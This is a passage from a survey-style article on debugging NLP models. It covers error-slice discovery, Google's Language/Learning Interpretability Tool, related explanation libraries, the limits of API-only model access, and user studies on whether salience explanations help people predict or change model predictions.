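where i and j range over the slice. Their method looks for the slice that best combines high loss with high compactness. In a new run of Domino's benchmark, its precision-at-10 was 47% on correlated slices, 61% on rare ones and 61% on mislabelled ones, compared with 36%, 53% and 52% for Domino. The measure still assumes that neighbours in the embedding share something a person would recognise, and for sarcastic reviews on different topics they may not.

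*HiBug2* (2025) distinguishes methods that form slices and then describe them, such as Domino, from methods that first have a large model tag every example with attributes and then search combinations of those attributes. The second approach gives slices that are easier to interpret, because each one is defined from the start. But some tags are wrong, and the number of combinations grows quickly. With 30 yes-or-no attributes, there are 4,060 ways to choose three.

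*GH-ESD* (2025), a method for vision tasks, uses a language model to propose possible failure patterns and a model that processes both images and text to check them against regions of the pictures. A developer using Errudite follows a similar process but proposes the patterns personally. *CB-SLICE* (2026) builds slices from concepts and still evaluates them against known slices, as Domino's benchmark did. Its main measure is how many of a discovered slice's examples come from the same true slice, which can favour many small slices over a few large ones.

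It is often unclear whether a generated answer counts as an error. *BehaviorBox* avoids this problem by looking for groups of text on which one language model does better than another.

Large language models still make mistakes on questions with a clear right answer, and these mistakes can share an attribute that no keyword captures. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 whether London or Montreal is further north, and it answered "Montreal". It also answered "South" when asked which way to go from Ulaanbaatar to Paris. Both answers are wrong and would fit a tendency to place colder cities further north, though two errors could fit many other explanations.

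In Zhang and colleagues' method, a person says whether a new example belongs with the earlier ones. A program learns from the answers and chooses the next example to ask about, usually the one it is least certain of. They tested this on toxic comments, using hidden states from Meta's open language model Llama 3.1 and features from a sparse autoencoder. After a few hundred answers, the program could recognise comments about women or Christians with high accuracy. For some slices based on readers' reactions, such as "disagree" and "sad", accuracy hardly improved with fewer than 1,000 answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that slices with similar words are easier to identify, which would also explain why Domino did best on comments about gender, race and religion.

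Their best result for "disagree" was an accuracy of 85.8% after 250 answers, out of 12,504 available. This is hard to interpret without knowing how common the slice is, because if 15% of comments belonged to it, a program that always answered "no" would reach 85%. People had also defined all of these slices beforehand, so the experiment measures how quickly a program learns to recognise a known slice, which is easier than finding one that nobody had in mind.

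## Tools that combine these views, and what their users learned

A developer who suspects that a slice is weak has to read some of its examples, explain a few predictions and test the explanation on altered text. In 2020 each of these steps often required its own program. Tenney and colleagues warned that switching between tools, or adapting a method from research code, could take days. LIT puts the displays in one browser window and links them, so selecting examples in one changes what the others show.

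### The negation case from start to finish

Tenney and colleagues used LIT to test how well a BERT sentiment classifier handles negation. They found the 56 SST reviews that contain "not" in the data table, and the metrics table showed that the model had classified all 56 correctly. With so few reviews, that result is consistent with a true accuracy as low as about 93.6%.

The score also doesn't show how BERT reached its answers. Tenney and colleagues opened one of the reviews, the negative line about the gangster movie. LIT's salience maps suggested that "not" and "ultimate" were important to the prediction. But the maps couldn't show whether BERT had combined the two words or simply treated "not" as unfavourable.

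When the researchers then deleted "not", the prediction became strongly positive. When they instead kept "not" and replaced "ultimate" with "worst", it became mildly positive.

Tenney and colleagues present both edits as checks on the maps, but the second is more informative. Suppose a model only adds up word scores, with the invented values −1.5 for "not", +1 for "ultimate", −2 for "worst" and 0 for every other word.

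| Wording | Sum of the word scores | BERT's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| "not the ultimate" | −0.5 | Negative |
| "the ultimate" | +1.0 | Strongly positive |
| "not the worst" | −3.5 | Mildly positive |

The adding model agrees with BERT on the first two wordings but not the third. Any model that adds up scores and treats both "not" and "worst" as negative would make the same mistake. BERT's prediction is mildly positive, which matches how most readers would take the phrase and suggests that BERT combines "not" with the next word.

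This is only one review, and "not the worst" is common enough that BERT may have learned it as a fixed phrase. A better test would be to make similar replacements in all 56 reviews. LIT's word replacer can do part of this, since it alters every selected example at once.

The links also let a user start from a disagreement between two models. LIT's confusion matrix can compare the models' predictions, and clicking a cell where they differ selects those examples. In one such example, one of two sentiment classifiers was wrong. Gradient-based maps highlighted the same words for both, so the maps alone would not have revealed the difference.

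Wexler and Tenney show a misclassified review in which the word "laughable" seemed to raise the positive score. A user can search the same window for other reviews with "laughable" and see whether the classifier gets those wrong too.

### How LIT's parts fit together

LIT can link these displays because every model and dataset comes with a typed description of its contents. For example, a model might judge whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The dataset's description lists two fields of type "text segment" and a label with three possible values. The model's description lists the same two text segments as inputs and a set of class probabilities as output. It also names the field that contains the correct answers.

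The rest of the program works from these types. The accuracy component compares the class probabilities with the correct answers in the named field, so this task needs no new code. The embedding plot appears if the model returns embeddings. For an unusual kind of output, a developer can define a new type and a component to display it.

The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT) has interchangeable components: models, datasets, metrics, generators that produce new examples, and interpreters that take a model and some examples and return output such as a salience map. To add a model, a developer writes a Python class with a prediction function and descriptions of the inputs and outputs. The class can wrap a model on a remote server or one written in TensorFlow or PyTorch, the two main software frameworks for neural networks.

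This flexibility means extra work for developers who use methods that need access to the inside of a model. To get a gradient norm, the developer has to make the model return its gradients along with the tokens. For integrated gradients, the model also has to accept embeddings as input, not just text, because the program feeds it a series of embeddings between the baseline and the input.

LIT's interface was also limited to about 10,000 examples at once in 2020, half the number of Amazon reviews that d'Eon and colleagues searched with the spotlight method. A random sample of that size is enough to estimate overall accuracy closely, but it would include only about 10 examples from a slice that makes up 0.1% of the data. Offline programs such as TensorFlow Model Analysis handle large datasets better, though Tenney and colleagues note that these programs provide only aggregate metrics.

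### The What-If Tool, AllenNLP Interpret and Captum

LIT builds on an earlier Google program for models of any kind. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes that program, which lets people test a model in hypothetical situations with little coding. The paper's examples include models that predict income or age from census records and a model that detects smiles in photographs of faces.

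Hypothetical edits are simpler in a table than in text. A user can change one field of a census record, such as a person's age, and the record is still valid, though the combination may be unlikely. Replacing one word in a sentence can make it ungrammatical or change the meaning of the other words.

The What-If Tool handles classification and regression (predicting a number). *A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) describes it as flexible because it accepts custom prediction functions, but notes that connecting a model requires programming skills. Wexler and Tenney saw a need for a separate tool for problems specific to language, and LIT added support for generated text and labelled spans.

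AllenNLP Interpret, released in 2019, was made for text from the start. It works closely with AllenNLP, a library for building language models, and focuses on explaining one example at a time. Braşoveanu and Andonie point out that the later façade-network study, described in the section on salience maps, could manipulate almost all of the tool's explanations.

Captum, also from 2019, is a general-purpose library for PyTorch models. Like AllenNLP Interpret, it has direct access to a model's internals, so it suits methods such as integrated gradients better than LIT does.

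| Tool | What it accepts | What it shows | Where it began |
|---|---|---|---|
| What-If Tool | Classification and regression models, through a prediction function | Effects of edits, importance of features, performance on subsets, fairness metrics | Tables and images |
| AllenNLP Interpret | Models built with AllenNLP | Explanations of single examples | Text |
| Captum | PyTorch models | Scores for the influence of each input | General-purpose |
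| LIT | Any model that a Python class can wrap | Predictions, salience, attention, embeddings, metrics, slices and edits | Text |

Captum would have been quicker for a developer who had a PyTorch classifier and only needed integrated gradients. LIT was more useful to someone who didn't yet know what was wrong with the model and so needed several kinds of evidence.

### When a model is reachable only through an interface

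OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights on its own servers. From 2020, customers could send the model text over the internet and receive its continuation, along with the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. A developer could connect GPT-3 to LIT by wrapping this interface in a Python class. But the class would have no embeddings, attention weights or gradients to pass on, so the displays that depend on them would be empty.

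Outside researchers had no access to GPT-3's gradients, so they couldn't compute a gradient norm or integrated gradients for it, or use HotFlip to choose replacement words. They had no access to its hidden states either, so they couldn't plot them, train probes on them or apply the logit lens. They also couldn't list the sentences that most activate a neuron.

The most serious loss was the ability to intervene. Only people with access to the weights can switch off an attention head and check whether the model's output changes.

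Some methods remained usable, but with limits. If a model returns probabilities for only the top few tokens, GLTR can pick out the most predictable words but can't rank the rest or calculate the entropy. LIME still works but takes a lot of computation. A single map made from 1,000 altered copies of a 600-token prompt requires the model to process up to 600,000 tokens.

Researchers without access to GPT-3's internals could still edit its inputs, run CheckList's tests, and measure accuracy overall and on slices of the data. They could also study the internals of a smaller open model such as GPT-2, but they then had to assume that GPT-3 worked the same way. A company can also replace or withdraw a model on its servers, after which nobody outside the company can repeat the tests.

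### A survey of the displays in May 2022

Researchers who had a transformer's weights could use several systems that aim to visualise the whole model. A survey by Braşoveanu and Andonie compared seven of them, including BertViz, VisBERT, exBERT and AttViz. All seven covered embeddings, attention heads and attention maps, but only exBERT and AttViz covered the model's outputs, and only a 2019 study of BERT's attention included an analysis of errors. The survey concludes that none of the systems covered every part of a transformer, perhaps because researchers hadn't agreed on what to show.

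Only exBERT and AttViz included a text corpus. Braşoveanu and Andonie consider this a serious gap, because many errors may come from faulty training text without researchers noticing. Even exBERT doesn't fully fill this gap, because a match in its reference text doesn't show what BERT learned from its own training data.

They also found that most visualisations seemed designed to show properties that researchers already knew neural networks had, and they wanted tools that would help people discover new ones. This is an overall impression, since the survey doesn't count discoveries. Showing known properties is a reasonable first step, because a display that can't reveal a familiar grammatical pattern is unlikely to be reliable on an unfamiliar one. But many of the published examples therefore provide little evidence of how well the displays work when the user doesn't know the answer.

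The comparison omits LIT, although Google had released it in 2020. LIT would have been one of the few entries with outputs and error analysis, and in the T5 case it also searched the training data. The survey may have omitted LIT because it focused on displays built specifically for transformers.

Braşoveanu and Andonie also complain that some of SHAP's charts are hard to read. One type colours features red or blue according to the direction of their influence but has no legend for its start and end values, so users have to consult the documentation. Experiments with users could test whether people understand such displays.

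### Predicting a model's answers

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict what a model will do, a property called simulatability. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students worked with one model that classified excerpts from film reviews and another that used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

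The study had two kinds of test:

- In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output on new inputs. They returned to the same 16 examples, now with explanations, and predicted the same new inputs again.
- In the counterfactual test, students saw an input with the model's prediction and had to say what the model would predict for an altered version. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

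Hase and Bansal closed some loopholes in earlier studies. When students had to predict the model's output for an input, they never saw an explanation for that input, because a LIME explanation, for example, reveals the output. Hase and Bansal also chose equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions from each class, so students couldn't succeed by working out the true label.

They compared LIME with four other methods. Anchor lists words that nearly guarantee the prediction when they are present. The prototype method shows a similar known case, and the decision-boundary method shows a series of edits that reverses the prediction. The composite method combines LIME with these three. The table gives the change in students' accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw explanations. It also gives their average rating, from 1 to 7, of how well the explanations showed the model's reasons.

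| Method | Change, film reviews | Rating, film reviews | Change, census records | Rating, census records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 | 4.78 | +11.25 | 5.36 |
| Anchor | +1.71 | 3.86 | +5.01 | 4.99 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | 4.45 | +1.68 | 4.20 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 | 3.85 | +5.27 | 4.61 |
| Composite | +3.80 | 4.47 | +0.33 | 5.10 |

Without explanations, students answered correctly about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on census records. LIME's gain on census records was the only statistically significant change in the table. When Hase and Bansal grouped the 2,166 responses by type of test instead, the prototype method had a significant gain of 9.53 points on counterfactual tests.

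Two significant results are not many out of the 20 comparisons in the two groupings, since one would be expected by chance at the 5% level. But the margins of error for film reviews ranged from about 9 to 13 points either way, so the study can't rule out a useful effect on text.

The ratings give reason not to judge explanations by how convincing they seem. Students rated LIME highest on film reviews, where it raised their accuracy by only one percentage point. In the counterfactual tests on reviews, Hase and Bansal estimated that a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer. They caution that this doesn't prove there is no relationship.

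In one case where the explanations fell short, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and students had to predict its rating of "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". The model rated it negative, but only 7 of 13 responses were correct after explanations. Anchor had named "bittersweet" as the condition for the positive prediction, so its explanation did not cover a sentence without that word. LIME had listed all three changed words, but with weights too small for any reader to expect the prediction to flip.

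### Editing with and without highlights

The students in that study couldn't test their own ideas on the model, as LIT's users can. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) let 173 people recruited online do this. The models had to distinguish genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The BERT classifier was right on 89.8% of reviews, but people are right only about 60% of the time, so participants had few reliable ideas of their own about the answer.

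For each review, a participant guessed the model's prediction and then had three minutes to edit the text to lower the model's confidence or change its prediction. Edits had to preserve the experience of the hotel that the review described. During 20 practice reviews, highlights marked the words that were important according to the explanation method, and updated with every edit. Ten test reviews, mixed in with the practice ones, had no highlights. Each group had about 25 people.

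Two of the groups got explanations from a much simpler "student" model, which adds up one weight per word. Arora and colleagues had trained the student on BERT's predictions for about 13,700 further hotel reviews, and it matched BERT 88.2% of the time. One group saw highlights based on the student's weights, and the other also saw a list of the 20 words that pointed most strongly to each answer.

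| Explanation of BERT | Correct guesses | Predictions flipped in practice | Predictions flipped in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Student's highlights | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| Student's highlights and word list | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% |

None of the explanations significantly improved people's guesses. Integrated gradients helped them flip predictions while the highlights were visible, but the benefit disappeared in the test. LIME didn't help in either phase. The student's highlights with the word list clearly helped in both phases. With the student's highlights alone, the gain in the test narrowly missed the 5% significance threshold.

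The word list's success makes sense because it describes the model's behaviour on all reviews and people can remember parts of it, whereas a word highlighted in one review may not occur in the next. Training the student requires only BERT's predictions, so researchers could also build one for a classifier they can reach only through an interface, where integrated gradients isn't available. The list helped people influence BERT's answers, but it didn't make them better at guessing those answers.

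Unfaithful explanations can't be the whole reason for the poor results. Two other groups worked with a simple model that adds up word weights, so its highlights were exactly right. People who saw the highlights guessed correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for those who didn't. During practice, they flipped 36.7% of predictions, compared with 8.2% for those without highlights, but in the test the figures were 16.0% and 15.0%. Accurate highlights on one review don't necessarily teach people how the model will treat another.

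Participants nevertheless relied on the highlights. Random choices would have put about 20% of their edits on the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words. With LIME, 67.2% of their first replacements fell on that fifth, compared with 50.8% for integrated gradients. Participants followed LIME's highlights more closely than any other method's, although LIME's were the least useful to them.

Experiments on images had also produced disappointing results. Arora and colleagues cite a study in which saliency maps didn't help people predict how a model would answer questions about pictures. In another, explanations didn't change how much people trusted a model that estimates a person's age from a photograph.

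### Over-trust among data scientists

Students and online workers may have done poorly because they don't inspect models for a living. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) studied data scientists using two existing tools, the SHAP software and one that builds generalised additive models. Such a model's prediction is the sum of a separate contribution from each feature, so a person can plot each contribution as a curve.

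The researchers interviewed six people to identify common problems in data scientists' work. They then watched 11 data scientists use the tools to look for such problems, and finally surveyed 197. According to Jude's short summary, *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), the data scientists tended to over-trust the tools.

The study concerned machine learning in general, so its result may not apply exactly to salience maps on text. Still, it suggests that professional experience is not enough to protect users from a misleading display. This result and the edits that followed LIME's highlights are reasons to treat a map as a suggestion about what to test next, as Tenney and colleagues did with the gangster review.

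None of these studies tested LIT. Arora and colleagues came closest, since their participants could edit text and watch the prediction and highlights change together. But those participants had no slices or metrics, so they could not check a hunch over many reviews at once. Linking all these views is plausibly useful, but the evidence comes mainly from case studies by LIT's own developers.

### LIT from 2022 to 2026

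LIT began with text and later expanded to images, the reverse of most of the methods it contains. PAIR's *Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)* describes version 0.4 as a tool for language models. In December 2022, version 0.5 changed "Language" in the name to "Learning" to reflect new features for images and tables, including SHAP values for tables (Wang, 2022, *LIT v0.5 Release*). The tool's website, PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool*, still describes its support for images and tables as preliminary.

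The developers then adapted LIT to text generators. Version 1.0, announced in September 2023, added metrics for question answering. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (2024) introduced a module that shows which parts of a prompt influenced the output. It can combine token scores into scores for words, sentences, lines or paragraphs, which makes the results for a long prompt easier to read. A user who gives a model several worked examples can see which example had the most influence, edit it and run the prompt again.

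The Sequence Salience module uses the gradient norm and gradient times input, and it worked immediately with GPT-2, Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. All four have public weights, so the restriction that began with GPT-3, whose weights are not public, remains. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* leaves to later work the question of when salience accurately predicts how a model's behaviour will change.

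Version 1.3 made it easier to run LIT on Google's cloud service. PAIR's *Releases* lists Gemini among the models people can examine with LIT's prompt-debugging features. But Google hasn't published Gemini's weights, so outside users can edit prompts and compare the answers but can't compute gradients.

Development of LIT appears to have slowed since then. The latest release as of July 2026 was version 1.3.1, from 20 December 2024 (Google, *lit-nlp 1.3.1*, 2024). The project's main page, PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, describes LIT as "under active development by a small team". PAIR has archived LLM Comparator, another of its tools for language models, but not LIT or the What-If Tool.

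Google was still recommending LIT in 2026 for debugging prompts written for Gemma. Google's *Prompt debugging with LIT* also suggests that the tool's visual displays can help policy and legal teams take part in examining a model. These teams may well notice harmful outputs that engineers miss. But if data scientists over-trust such displays, colleagues with less technical training probably will too, unless someone shows them how to change a highlighted word and check whether the output changes.
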